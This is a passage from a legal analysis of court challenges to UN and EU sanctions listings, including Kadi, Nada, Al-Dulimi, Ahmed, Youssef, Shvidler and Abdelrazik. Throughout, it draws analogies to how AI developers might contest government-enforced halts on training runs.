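The 2010 reasoning and the 2013 rule led to the same result for Kadi, but the difference could decide other listed people's cases. Under the 2010 reasoning, every EU listing that copied a bare UN summary would have been unlawful, whereas under the 2013 rule a court can uphold such a listing if the person admits the important facts or offers no serious answer to them.

Kadi had complained that the Commission never tried to get the evidence from the UN. The court made seeking such evidence part of the authority's duty of careful examination. In later cases, EU courts have held that an authority can defend a decision only with evidence it had when it took the decision, so it can't wait for a lawsuit before asking for that evidence.

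The Sanctions Committee or the proposing state might refuse to supply evidence, which would leave the EU with a listing that it could neither defend in court nor drop without defying the UN. The judges spoke of "effective cooperation" between the EU and the UN but did not say what should happen if it fails. They did not have to resolve that problem in this case because the UN had already removed Kadi from its list.

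A ministry that received only a short notice that an AI system had crossed a threshold would be in much the same position as the Commission. The developer would be better placed than Kadi, because it would have its own test results and could submit a detailed technical rebuttal.

### Closed material

Sometimes the authority has the evidence but wants to keep it from the person, usually to protect an intelligence source. The Grand Chamber set out how judges should deal with such closed material, borrowing heavily from *ZZ*, a ruling a month earlier on a man Britain had refused to admit on security grounds.

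An authority cannot withhold evidence from the court on grounds of secrecy. The judges examine the material and decide whether there are good reasons to withhold it from the person concerned. If they think that person could safely see all or part of it, they give the authority a chance to disclose it. If the authority still refuses, they decide on the disclosed material alone. If the secrecy is justified, they look for a compromise, such as a summary of the contents, and consider how much less weight to give the evidence because the person could not respond to it.

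The judges left open the possibility that a court could rely on evidence that the person had not received even in summary, as long as the court made some allowance for that.

In November 2013 the court applied these rules to Fulmen, an Iranian company on the EU's own sanctions list. The EU Council's whole case was one sentence saying that Fulmen had helped install electrical equipment at the Qom/Fordoo nuclear site before the site became public knowledge, according to a later judgment of the General Court of the European Union. The EU Council said the supporting evidence was confidential, and it lost. The UK Human Rights Blog (2013) was sceptical of this excuse because the EU Council had never sought the court's agreement to a confidential procedure.

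The General Court had no detailed rules for such a procedure until 2015, when it added Article 105 to its Rules of Procedure. Abazi and Eckes (2018), in *EU Closed Evidence by Stealth*, trace the change to a lack of trust. Governments would not share secrets with the court, and the court kept annulling counter-terrorism sanctions because it had not seen the evidence for them. Article 105 now lets the court base a judgment on material that the other side has never seen, even in summary. The material must be essential to the decision, the court must use no more of it than strictly necessary, and it must take into account that the other side could not comment on it.

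Abazi and Eckes argue that these limits are not enough. The European Court of Human Rights requires that people receive at least the gist of the secret evidence against them, and a national court that followed the EU's procedure could breach that requirement. The objection seems right for a case that depends mainly on secret evidence, because judges who are instructed to bear in mind that someone could not reply still do not know what he would have said.

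The dispute is still theoretical because, as far as is publicly known, the General Court has never used the procedure. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *security rules applicable to information or material produced before the General Court* (2016) do cover the handling of material submitted under it, and the General Court of the European Union (2025) kept the procedure in its practice rules. One likely reason it has not been used is that the EU Council now relies heavily on public sources, which it has no need to hide.

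### How EU courts have applied the test since

Most recent cases concern the EU's own sanctions on Russia, Belarus and Syria. The EU Council chooses the names on these lists and collects the evidence itself, so it can remove someone without breaching a UN obligation, and it can't argue that another body holds the evidence. The cases are therefore a good guide to how much proof is enough, but they give little indication of what judges would do if an international body refused to share its evidence.

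The rule that a first freeze may come without warning still applies. In January 2025, the General Court rejected a complaint from the Russian telecoms company MegaFon that it should have had a hearing before the EU listed it in 2023, according to EUobserver's *EU can sanction Russians without warning, court says*.

A listing can rest on public material such as press articles, not only on secret intelligence or official documents. In September 2025 the General Court dismissed a challenge by the Russian billionaire Alisher Usmanov. eucrim's *CJEU Rulings on Restrictive EU Measures against Russia* reports that the court accepted such material, provided that it was specific, precise and consistent. The court also repeated that one valid ground is enough to uphold a listing. The Syrian businessman Amer Foz lost on that principle in December 2025. Global Sanctions' *EU Court rejects Amer Foz’s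 applications* (2025) explains that the EU Council had too little evidence that he and his brother had carried out a particular project together, but his 2024 listing stood on other grounds.

The EU Council has also made its task easier by changing what it must prove. In its Syrian sanctions, it once had to show that a businessman supported or benefited from the regime. It then rewrote the criteria so that being a leading businessperson operating in Syria was enough, and left it to the person to show that he had no connection with the regime. EU judges review such general criteria only for manifest error, but check more closely whether a particular person meets them. Usmanov lost under a similar criterion for Russia because his stakes in metals and telecoms companies satisfied it. The founders of a halt regime could likewise choose a threshold that is easy to verify, such as the computing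 power used in a training run. Proving that a system is dangerous would be much harder.

Even so, the EU Council does lose some cases. In 2024 the General Court annulled early listings of Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman, two businessmen connected with Russia's Alfa Bank, because the Council had not sufficiently substantiated its reasons for listing them, as Courthouse News reported.

Many of the EU Council's more recent defeats concern old evidence. In September 2025 the court annulled two decisions to keep sanctions on the former Russian businessman Dmitry Pumpyanskiy. According to Euronews (2025), the judges held that executive posts he had held a year earlier were not enough by themselves. In February 2026 the daughter of the head of Transneft, Russia's state-controlled pipeline company, won her case because the Council had produced no fresh evidence for reimposing sanctions (Beaver, 2026,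 *Transneft CEO's Daughter Wins EU Sanctions Appeal*).

In *Mikail Safarbekovich Gutseriev v Council of the European Union* (2026), decided on 13 May, the General Court of the European Union annulled the EU Council's February 2025 decision to keep Gutseriev, a Russian businessman, on its Belarus list. The Council relied on old evidence and lacked evidence for other claims. According to Global Sanctions' *EU Court annuls Mikhail Gutseriev’s February 2025 Belarus listing* (2026), the grounds about energy rested entirely on an oil dispute from 2020, and the Council could not prove its allegation that Gutseriev had met President Lukashenko in 2023. The Council also pointed out that Lukashenko's daughter-in-law had won a music competition that Gutseriev ran, but the judges did not accept this as proof of current ties to the regime.

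Age alone doesn't disqualify evidence. In the Foz case, the court accepted an older report on Foz's links to trade with Islamic State because the situation in Syria had not changed since his earlier listings. Old facts must still be relevant to the present, and whether they are depends on the kind of fact. A shareholding may last for decades, but a meeting or a donation soon loses its relevance.

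The EU Council still wins major cases. In July 2026 the General Court upheld the Council's listing of Dmitry Beloglazov over a scheme to buy a shareholding from the sanctioned businessman Oleg Deripaska, according to Global Sanctions' *EU General Court rejects Beloglazov’s Russia de-listing case* (2026). In September the court upheld the sanctions on Roman Abramovich, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *War in Ukraine* (2026).

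Hearing people before a renewal has become routine. In January 2025 the EU Council sent Viktor Chevtsov, a businessman on the Belarus list, revised reasons and a file of evidence, and gave him two weeks to comment, according to the judgment published by lagen.nu. He still won his case in April 2026, but the judgment covered only his 2024 and 2025 listings, as Lester (2026) notes in *EU General Court annuls Viktor Chevtsov’s previous 2024 and 2025 Belarus listings*, and the EU Council had already relisted him that February. Gutseriev also remained under sanctions after winning, because the EU Council had already renewed his listing on the same grounds.

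## Nada and Al-Dulimi: the European Court of Human Rights and Switzerland

The Kadi judgments bind only the EU, which Switzerland has never joined. Switzerland carries out Security Council sanctions through its own ordinances. But it is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so people who say it has violated their rights can sue it in the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg once they have tried the Swiss courts. Nada and Al-Dulimi, two men on UN lists, did so and won. Because the Convention is a treaty, their cases raised the problem that Article 103 of the UN Charter appears to put a state's duty to obey the Security Council above it. The EU's judges had largely avoided this problem by relying on the EU's own constitution.

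### When a court holds back

The Strasbourg court already had a doctrine, called equivalent protection, for states that act on an international organisation's orders. It resembles the approach Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took in its two *Solange* ("as long as") decisions. In *Solange I* (1974), a trading company had forfeited a deposit under European Community farm rules and argued that this violated its German constitutional rights. The court held that it would test Community law against those rights as long as the Community had no adequate catalogue of rights. By the time of *Solange II* (1986), the Community's Court of Justice had built up its own case law on fundamental rights, and the German court agreed to stop testing Community law as long as the Community's protection of rights stayed broadly comparable to Germany's.

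The European Court of Human Rights took a similar line in *Bosphorus* (2005). After losing in the EU's highest court, the airline whose aircraft Ireland had impounded under UN sanctions sued Ireland in Strasbourg. The judges did not want states to escape the Convention by handing powers to an international body. Nor did they want to obstruct international cooperation by reviewing everything such a body required. Separate opinions in the European Court of Human Rights' *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016) restate the conditions on which the court holds back:

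- The organisation left the state no discretion. A state that had a choice is fully responsible for what it chose.
- The organisation protects fundamental rights to a level comparable to the Convention's, though not necessarily identical. Both the rights and the procedures for enforcing them count.
- The protection was not manifestly deficient in the particular case.

The airline lost again because Ireland had applied an EU regulation that gave it no choice, and the EU had courts that protected fundamental rights. The Security Council, by contrast, had no court that could hear the people on its lists.

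### Nada: a travel ban around an enclave

Youssef Nada, a businessman with Italian and Egyptian nationality, had lived since 1970 in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres in Switzerland, separated from the rest of Italy by Lake Lugano. The Sanctions Committee listed him on 9 November 2001, two days after the United States blocked the assets of a bank he chaired. In January 2002, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), the Security Council also ordered states to stop listed people from entering or crossing their territory. For most listed people this only prevented foreign travel, but Nada could not reach the rest of Italy without crossing Switzerland.

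According to the Swiss government, the ban affected him in practice only from October 2003, when the canton of Ticino withdrew his border permit because UN monitors had criticised how freely he moved. He was then in his seventies, with only one kidney and a fractured hand, and he said the ban prevented him from having surgery on the hand. The authorities refused several requests to travel for medical treatment or legal proceedings. They granted two exemptions, of one day and two days, which he did not use because he thought them too short for the journeys.

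The Swiss federal prosecutor opened an investigation into Nada in October 2001 and closed it in May 2005, having found the accusations unsubstantiated. Nada then asked the government to take him off the Swiss list, but it refused because he was still on the UN's. In November 2007 Switzerland's highest court, the Federal Court, agreed that the country had to keep him listed. It admitted that he had no effective remedy and that his position was practically house arrest, and it told the authorities to grant every exemption the UN rules allowed.

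In September 2012, seventeen Strasbourg judges unanimously found that Switzerland had violated Nada's right to respect for his private and family life. They began with the presumption, from *Al-Jedda* (2011), that the Security Council does not intend to make states breach fundamental human rights and must use clear language if it does. British forces had interned Al-Jedda in Iraq without charge. The presumption helped him because no resolution had required Britain to intern him, but it did not help Nada because the resolution expressly ordered the travel ban.

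The judges found for Nada on another ground, holding that Switzerland had an "admittedly limited but nevertheless real" latitude in carrying out the resolution and had used too little of it. The Charter lets states choose how they implement resolutions, and this one allowed travel for court proceedings. The Swiss authorities had not sufficiently considered Nada's age, health, nationality and the unusual location of his home. They had not helped him ask the UN for a broader exemption, or encouraged Italy to seek his removal from the list. They also waited until September 2009, more than four years after the Swiss investigation closed, to tell the Sanctions Committee that investigators had found nothing, and the committee removed him from the list three weeks later.

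The judges thought that an earlier letter from Switzerland might have freed Nada sooner. That is possible, but when Italy asked for his removal from the list in July 2008, after dropping its own case against him, the committee refused within ten days. According to the Swiss government, the United States, which had proposed the listing, asked for his removal in July 2009. The American request probably mattered more than the Swiss letter.

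Four of the seventeen judges did not believe the resolution gave Switzerland any real latitude. Giorgio Malinverni objected that an exception for court proceedings is not a general discretion. Three others, led by the court's president, Nicolas Bratza, thought Switzerland had to enforce the ban but also do whatever the resolution permitted to soften it, such as granting exemptions and passing on the results of its investigation. Their reasoning is a sounder basis for the judgment because it doesn't depend on finding discretion where the Security Council left none. By the same reasoning, a ministry that had no power to cancel a halt finding might still have to forward a developer's new test results to the international body.

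The court also found that Nada had no effective remedy, because the Swiss courts had refused to examine whether the ban violated his rights. Citing the 2008 *Kadi* judgment, it held that nothing in the resolutions prevented Switzerland from setting up a way to review its own measures. Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, considered this the more important finding in practice. In a report that the court later quoted, he took it to require a full national review of facts and law by a body with the power to lift the measures. He also stressed how widely the finding applied, since the Convention then bound 47 states, including three permanent members of the Security Council. (Russia, one of the three, ceased to be a party in 2022.) In its next sanctions case against Switzerland, the court required less than Emmerson had expected.

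### Al-Dulimi: confiscation on the strength of a list

According to the Security Council, Khalaf Al-Dulimi, an Iraqi living in Jordan, had been head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services. He was also managing director of Montana Management, a Panamanian company with money in Switzerland. In May 2003, Resolution 1483 required states to freeze the assets of the fallen regime's senior officials "without delay" and transfer them immediately to a development fund for Iraq. The owners would lose their assets permanently, whereas Kadi had kept legal ownership of his frozen money. A separate sanctions committee for Iraq chose the names, and in April 2004 it listed Al-Dulimi and the company.

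Al-Dulimi first appealed to the committee. Its chair asked him for supporting documents, and in January 2005 he replied that he wanted to give evidence in person. This was unsuccessful, so he asked Switzerland to go ahead with the confiscation procedure. In November 2006 the economics ministry ordered the confiscation of nearly 270 million Swiss francs: about 164.7 million and 104.7 million that the company held at two banks, and 86,000 that belonged to Al-Dulimi himself.

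The Federal Court dismissed the appeals in January 2008. It checked that both appellants were on the UN list and that the money belonged to them, but refused to consider whether they should have been listed. It held that the Charter prevails over the Convention unless a peremptory norm is at stake, and that the right to a fair hearing is not such a norm. It cited the 2005 judgment of the EU's lower court in *Kadi*, which had taken the same view.

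The Federal Court also held that Switzerland had nothing to decide, because the Security Council had specified what to do with the money and the committee had supplied the names. It contrasted this with Resolution 1373 of 2001, which requires states to freeze terrorist assets but leaves them to identify the terrorists. An EU court had held that people listed under that resolution were entitled to procedural safeguards. The founders of an AI regime would also have to choose whether an international body or each state identifies the systems covered. If a treaty set a capability threshold and left each state to decide which systems had crossed it, a government could hardly argue in its courts that it had only carried out someone else's decision.

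The Federal Court allowed the applicants a last chance to apply to the UN under its new removal procedure. They applied in June 2008, and the UN turned them down in January 2009. Switzerland then postponed the transfer until the European Court of Human Rights had ruled.

### Reading a resolution to permit review

On 21 June 2016 the Grand Chamber held by 15 votes to 2 that Switzerland had violated the applicants' right of access to a court under Article 6 of the Convention. It agreed with Switzerland that the right to a fair hearing is not a peremptory norm, that Article 103 of the UN Charter is a basic element of international law, and that the decision to confiscate the old regime's assets belonged to the Security Council.

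The judges then extended the presumption from *Al-Jedda*. If a resolution contains no "clear or explicit wording" that rules out judicial supervision of national measures, states must read it as allowing their courts enough scrutiny to prevent arbitrariness. Resolution 1483 contained no such wording, so on this reading Switzerland could have let a court check the listing and still complied. Its obligations therefore did not conflict, and the judges did not have to decide whether the Charter prevails over the Convention or whether equivalent protection applies to the UN.

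Six of the fifteen judges who found a violation rejected or doubted this reading. Judge Helen Keller argued that a duty to freeze "without delay" and transfer "immediately" leaves no time for a court case. She added that no UN body had read the resolution as the majority did, and neither had Switzerland or the British and French governments, which had intervened on its side. Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, joined by three colleagues, accused the majority of reinventing the text. He pointed to a clause that exempts assets already subject to a judgment or lien, which in his view covered only decisions that predated the resolution. This suggests that the drafters had thought about courts and made no room for new cases. Kūris (2016), in *Concurring Opinion of Judge Kūris*, found it difficult to accept that Switzerland had much meaningful latitude, but thought that it had violated the Convention either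 way.

Linos-Alexandre Sicilianos, defending the majority, thought the exemption showed that the duty to transfer assets was not unconditional, since a dispute over them would be enough to exempt them. That reading is hard to reconcile with the word "prior" in the clause, and as Keller pointed out, the assets in this case clearly did not qualify for the exemption. The majority's approach works better as a rule about drafting than as an account of what the Security Council meant in 2003. It forces the Council to say so openly if it wants to exclude the courts, and Britain and France, both bound by the Convention, could veto such wording.

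The judgment does not tell governments what to do if the Security Council ever explicitly excludes review by the courts. Keller complained that the court had told states "zero, zilch, nada" about this. She and Pinto de Albuquerque would have applied the equivalent protection test. Switzerland had no choice about implementing the sanctions, and it had conceded that the UN's procedures did not give protection equivalent to the Convention's, so in their view it had to provide domestic review.

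Sicilianos replied that equivalent protection could never help in a case like this one, because the doctrine is unnecessary if the obligations don't conflict, and Article 103 already determines which prevails if they do. He noted that no other international organisation has such a clause in its founding treaty. If a new treaty outside the UN created a body to issue halt findings, a European government could not rely on Article 103 to defend enforcing them. It would have to rely on equivalent protection under *Bosphorus*, and its chances would depend heavily on whether the body gave developers a fair hearing. Strasbourg has already applied versions of the doctrine to NATO and the European Patent Organisation. A government enforcing a Security Council decision could invoke Article 103, but after *Al-Dulimi* it would first have to show that the resolution clearly excluded review.

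### The arbitrariness test and the EU test

The Grand Chamber did not ask national courts to decide whether a sanction is wise, or to hold a full trial of the allegations. They have to make sure that the listing is not arbitrary, and the same duty applies to companies as to individuals. According to the European Court of Human Rights, this has several practical consequences:

- The listed person must have a genuine opportunity to put evidence before a court.
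- The court must examine any "substantiated and tenable" claim that the listing is arbitrary.
- It must be able to obtain sufficiently precise information to do so, through a confidential procedure if necessary.
- If it cannot get that information, this is a strong sign that the measure is arbitrary, particularly if the problem persists.

On paper, this test is easier for a government to satisfy than the one in the EU's 2013 *Kadi* judgment, under which the authority must prove at least one sufficient reason for the listing. Sicilianos called the Strasbourg scrutiny "admittedly minimal" and thought the burden of proof lay on the listed person, at least at the outset. Pinto de Albuquerque nevertheless considered it very close to the EU standard. His view is plausible where the evidence is secret, because a government with only a bare UN summary would have trouble defending a disputed listing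 under either test.

Kadi would probably have won in both courts, and Al-Dulimi might have lost in both because he never gave the Swiss or Strasbourg judges a precise argument that he did not belong on the list. The two courts' legal tests are more likely to give different results when the authority has only limited evidence. A Strasbourg-style court could uphold the listing because it was not arbitrary, while an EU court could annul it because the evidence was too thin. Disputes over AI halt findings would often be of this kind, since test results on an AI system can be real evidence and still leave experts divided.

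Keller offered the most practical account of what a national court should do. It could hear the listed people and use public information to check whether the listing was obviously unfounded. If it needed more information, the government could ask the UN, and the court could set a deadline after which it would unfreeze the assets. The deadline stops the international body from blocking review simply by not answering. But it could also force the government to disobey the Security Council, the conflict the majority had tried to avoid.

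Ineta Ziemele, one of the two dissenters, accepted that the resolution allowed judicial scrutiny but thought that the Federal Court had provided it. She pointed out that the applicants had complained about the UN's procedure and had never denied their links to the regime. The majority replied that the Swiss authorities had not relied on that omission when they refused to examine the complaints. Ziemele also objected that the judgment did not make clear how strict a court's scrutiny must be or which kinds of claim it must cover. She warned that if courts everywhere treated the judgment as a precedent for scrutinising the Security Council's orders, it would be "the beginning of the end for some elements of global governance".

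Her complaint about clarity is fair. The majority also stressed that the applicants had been unable to challenge the confiscation for many years, and Pinto de Albuquerque asked whether a shorter period would have changed the result. The judgment doesn't specify how long a delay is acceptable. An AI developer could lose its lead over competitors in a few months, so it would want to know how long a state may enforce a halt before a judge reviews it.

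### What Switzerland did afterwards

The applicants won but did not immediately get their money back. On the day of the judgment, the Federal Office of Justice's *Switzerland breached European Convention in Al-Dulimi case* (2016) explained that Al-Dulimi had 90 days to ask the Federal Court to revise its 2008 decision, and that his assets would stay frozen until that process ended. The Strasbourg court awarded no compensation because Switzerland had not carried out the confiscation and any financial loss was still hypothetical.

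The Federal Court already examined the substance of complaints about sanctions that Switzerland had itself chosen to impose. It examined and rejected one in 2013 from a man on Switzerland's Syrian list, which followed the EU's, and another in 2014 from someone connected with Egypt's former president Hosni Mubarak. After *Al-Dulimi*, Switzerland had to provide review for UN listings as well.

The Committee of Ministers, through which European governments supervise how states carry out Strasbourg judgments, closed the case in September 2022. Its *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. against Switzerland* (2022) records that the Federal Court now examines listed people's complaints on the merits, and that Swiss law gives them full access to a judge when they seek removal from a sanctions list, even one based on UN sanctions. By then Al-Dulimi and his company were off the UN and Swiss lists,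 so their assets were no longer frozen. Switzerland therefore never had to decide whether to release money that the Security Council still required it to hand over.

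## Ahmed and Abdelrazik: challenges in Britain and Canada

The courts in Luxembourg and Strasbourg tested asset freezes against protected rights. In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court decided a similar dispute, *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (*Ahmed*), on the narrower ground of whether Parliament had given ministers the power to impose such freezes.

### Two orders under an Act of 1946

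Britain carried out Security Council sanctions through the United Nations Act 1946. When the Council calls for measures short of force, section 1 lets the government make by order whatever provision appears "necessary or expedient" to apply them. Parliament receives these orders for information but does not vote on them. Every speaker in the 1946 debates seems to have had sanctions against aggressive states in mind, and nobody mentioned measures against people living in Britain.

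The Treasury had used this power to make two orders in 2006. The Terrorism Order implemented Resolution 1373, under which each state decides whom to list. The order let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it had reasonable grounds to suspect. The Al-Qaida Order applied automatically to everyone on the UN list.

Five men challenged the orders. Three were brothers from East London whom the police had never arrested or charged with a terrorist offence. By the time of the hearing, two of the brothers had disappeared and all three marriages had broken down. The fourth man, Mohammed al-Ghabra, was subject to both orders. The Foreign Office told him that he could ask the UN to remove him from its list, but did not tell him that Britain had requested the listing.

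The fifth was Hani Youssef, an Egyptian in London whom the UN had listed in September 2005 at the request of a state that refused to let Britain name it. He had had no access to money since then. His wife needed a Treasury licence to receive the family's welfare benefits, and for years she had to report every item of household spending. The foreign secretary thought Youssef no longer belonged on the list, and in June 2009 Britain asked the Sanctions Committee to remove him. Several members were not ready to agree, so the Treasury kept the freeze in place.

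### Why general words were not enough

The five men could not succeed under the Human Rights Act 1998, which lets British courts apply the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the highest court, had held that a state's duty to obey the Security Council overrides its Convention obligations. The Supreme Court followed that ruling while the European Court of Human Rights was considering the 2007 case.

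The judges turned to the principle of legality, an older common law rule that a statute takes away basic rights only if it does so expressly or by necessary implication. Lord Hoffmann had explained why in an earlier case. Parliament may legislate against fundamental rights, but it "must squarely confront what it is doing and accept the political cost". If broad wording were enough, members might vote for a bill without noticing what it allowed.

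The Treasury argued that the men on the UN list still had their right of access to a court, because a judge could check whether their names were on the list. Lord Phillips, the court's president, called this argument "unreal". The listing froze their money, and no British court could examine the reasons for it. Lord Hope, who wrote the leading judgment, accepted that the 1946 Act allowed some interference with property, since it expressly lets the government provide for punishing people who break an order. He treated the permitted interference as a question of degree, and held that a freeze this severe, with no time limit and no effective way to challenge it, needed Parliament's express authority.

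The Terrorism Order failed for a different reason. The Treasury chose the names itself, and people could challenge its decisions in court under a 2008 Act. But the Order covered people whom the Treasury merely suspected, while Resolution 1373 refers only to people who commit or facilitate terrorist acts. Lord Phillips thought the resolution was aimed at criminals, so a long-term freeze should normally require a conviction. Lord Rodger replied that this would wreck the system, because a financier in a weak state might never face trial. He considered the suspicion test a sensible way to carry out the resolution, but thought only Parliament could adopt it.

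The court struck down the Terrorism Order unanimously and the automatic freeze for UN-listed people by six votes to one, according to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2010).

Lord Brown, dissenting, held that the 1946 Act let ministers give effect to UN listings because the Security Council had said exactly what Britain must do. He asked what would be gained by sending the matter back to Parliament, which could hardly refuse without breaching the UN Charter. Lord Rodger conceded that there might be no adverse political consequences, but insisted that elected members should knowingly adopt a system that was bound to trap some innocent people. Rodger's answer is persuasive as a matter of democratic principle, but Brown more accurately predicted how much Parliament would do for people on the UN list.

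Companies also have property and access to the courts, so a developer could use the same argument against a ministry that enforced a halt finding under an old, general power. The argument would be weaker on severity, because Lord Hope relied heavily on how the freezes affected people, whom he described as effectively prisoners of the state. Stopping a training run does nothing comparable. The developer's strongest point would be that no court could examine the finding.

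### No suspension, and a new law within days

The Treasury asked the court to delay its order by six weeks for the UN-listed people and eight weeks for the others, so that new rules could replace the old ones. At the time, 59 people and entities were subject to asset freezes under three versions of the Terrorism Order. Another 22 in Britain were on the UN list.

In a second judgment on 4 February, also called *Her Majesty’s Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010), six of the seven judges refused to suspend the court's first ruling. An order that a minister had no power to make has never had legal effect, so a suspension would not make the freezes lawful, even temporarily. The Treasury admitted this, but wanted the delay because banks would probably keep the accounts blocked in the meantime. Lord Phillips answered that the court should not help to "obfuscate the effect of its judgment".

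Lord Hope dissented this time. He pointed to the three months the EU's judges had allowed in *Kadi*, and thought the risk of money reaching terrorists outweighed the risk of confusing people. Youssef himself did not object to a delay in his case. His lawyer said Youssef preferred a delay to emergency legislation without proper scrutiny.

Parliament responded with emergency legislation. The Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010 became law on 10 February, six days after the second judgment, and treated the Terrorism Orders as validly made until the end of the year. A permanent Act replaced it in December. That Act raised the test for a long-term freeze from reasonable suspicion to reasonable belief and gave people a right of appeal to the High Court. The men had therefore won stronger protections for people the Treasury chose to target, but not the immediate release of their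 own money.

The ruling changed less for people on the UN list, because the EU regulation from the *Kadi* litigation still applied to them directly in Britain. It removed the British order that backed the regulation with criminal penalties, but the Treasury planned to restore the penalties through the statute that gave effect to EU law.

A government could avoid this rush. Lord Rodger suggested that the 1946 Act might support a short-lived order if Parliament replaced it with legislation as soon as practicable. The Treasury considered the idea but concluded from the judgment as a whole that such an order would not be appropriate. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 now lets judges in England and Wales delay a quashing order and treat the defective measure as valid in the meantime. A court that found a fault in an order stopping an AI training run could therefore leave the order in force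 while Parliament corrected it.

### Youssef and the government's own vote

After defeating the order that froze his money, Youssef challenged Britain's role in putting him on the list. In 2005 Britain had placed a hold on the proposal to list him and then lifted it. Because the Sanctions Committee decides by consensus, Britain could have blocked the listing by itself, so Youssef could challenge its decision to lift the hold without suing the UN.

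Youssef lost in the UK Supreme Court in *R (Youssef) v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016). One of his arguments was that other states on the committee had relied on information obtained by torture. The court held that this did not taint the British decision, because the foreign secretary had not relied on such material himself. Courts can review acts of foreign policy, such as lifting the hold, but they do so cautiously.

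Youssef also wanted the judges to decide for themselves whether he met the criteria for listing. SCC Online reports that they refused because the Security Council had given that task to the states on the committee. The court said that a proportionality test, used to determine whether a measure goes further than its aim justifies, would not have changed the result. It added that even if the 2005 decision had been flawed, later events would have made a remedy inappropriate.

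Under the ruling, a government that sits on an international body must vote lawfully. A court can check that the government applied the right test, but it will not redo the assessment. This review is possible only where the state has a seat, so a developer in a country with no vote on a halt finding would have no such vote to challenge.

### The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018

Britain passed the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 to have its own sanctions law after leaving the EU. The Act expressly authorises ministers to freeze assets, and requires regulations that carry out a UN listing to cover the people the UN has named. The argument that won *Ahmed* relied on the vagueness of the 1946 Act, so it is no longer available against an ordinary freeze.

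Someone a British minister has put on a British sanctions list can ask the minister to lift the sanctions and go to court if the minister refuses, but someone on the UN list can only ask the foreign secretary to use "best endeavours" to get the name removed. A court can review a refusal to try under the ordinary principles of judicial review, but a successful challenge only commits Britain to making an effort. That may achieve little. In 2009 Britain tried to get Youssef's name removed, and the UN committee left him on the list.

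This is roughly what Lord Brown had expected. Parliament considered the question directly and still did not give any court the power to release the money of people on the UN list. It is doubtful whether the arrangement would satisfy the Strasbourg court after *Al-Dulimi*, under which national judges must be able to check a UN listing for arbitrariness. A British court could declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, but the Act would stay in force until Parliament changed it.

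### Shvidler and the margin for ministers

British courts are also reluctant to second-guess sanctions that Britain was free not to impose. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Britain sanctioned Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen and long-standing business associate of Roman Abramovich. He argued that the asset freeze interfered disproportionately with his property and his private and family life. The company Dalston Projects made a similar complaint about the government's detention of its yacht in London.

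Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects both lost in the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). Zybutz (2025) explains in *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* that the majority held that judges must assess proportionality for themselves, but must allow ministers a wide margin in deciding how to respond to Russia. In practice, the outcome depended mostly on that margin. The human rights group REDRESS points out in *UK Supreme Court Ruling Affirms Government's Sanctions Regime* that a win for Shvidler would probably have encouraged dozens of others to sue.

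Lord Leggatt, the sole dissenter, called Shvidler's treatment "Orwellian" and warned against making guilt by association a normal part of British law. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) compares his opinion with Lord Atkin's lone dissent in the wartime case *Liversidge v Anderson*, in which he objected to letting a minister detain people without real scrutiny by the courts. Lord Hope had invoked the same dissent at the start of *Ahmed*. The comparison is apt, but the legal question had changed since 2010, when ministers were reading an old Act too broadly and judges could stop them by holding that Parliament had not authorised their actions. By 2025 a statute clearly allowed what ministers did, so judges who wanted to stop them had to say that the policy itself went too far.

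A developer that told a British court that a halt was disproportionate would face the same margin, and probably a wider one if a treaty also bound the government. It would have a better chance if it could show that the ministry had the facts wrong, for instance because the ministry had identified the wrong model.

### Abdelrazik: a travel ban and a right to come home

The Canadian government lost because of how it used a valid power. Abousfian Abdelrazik had come to Canada from Sudan as a refugee in 1990 and become a citizen. In 2003 he went back to visit his sick mother. The Sudanese authorities detained him twice, for about twenty months in all, and he said they tortured him. His Canadian passport expired while he was in custody. In July 2006 the Sanctions Committee listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda, a few days after the United States put him on its own lists.

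Canada's police and its intelligence service both told the government in 2007 that they had no current, substantial information against Abdelrazik. Canada forwarded his request for removal from the UN list, and the committee rejected it without giving reasons. From April 2008 he lived in the Canadian embassy in Khartoum. Officials promised him an emergency passport if he produced a paid ticket home. He got a ticket for 3 April 2009, but about two hours before departure the foreign minister refused the passport in a one-sentence letter citing national security.

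In *Abdelrazik v. Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2009), Canada argued before the Federal Court that the UN travel ban, the same one that had confined Nada, was keeping Abdelrazik out of the country. The ban makes an exception for a state's own nationals, so Canada could let him in. But Canada argued that the ban did not allow him to fly through other countries' airspace, which he would have to do to get there.

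Justice Russel Zinn rejected this reading for several reasons:

- The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation speaks of airspace "above" a state's territory, which suggested to him that airspace is not part of the territory.
- When Canada reported to the UN on how it enforced the ban, it cited only its immigration law, which does not apply to people flying overhead.
- On the government's reading, the exception would help only a citizen who was already standing at the Canadian border.
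- The committee's own guidance said that states need not report the transit of a listed person who was using the exception for nationals.

The aviation point is weak, since the same convention gives each state complete sovereignty over its airspace. The argument from absurdity is much stronger, and the committee's guidance supports it. Like the Strasbourg judges in *Al-Dulimi*, Zinn interpreted the UN text in a way that avoided the conflict. His reading had more support in the text, because this resolution contained an exception that fitted the case.

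With the UN ban no longer an obstacle, only the minister's refusal kept Abdelrazik in Sudan. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms gives every citizen the right to enter Canada, and Zinn held that this obliges the government to issue an emergency passport to a citizen who needs one to get home. The government could have justified a refusal on security grounds, but it offered no evidence. Zinn added that he would have found bad faith if the case had required it.

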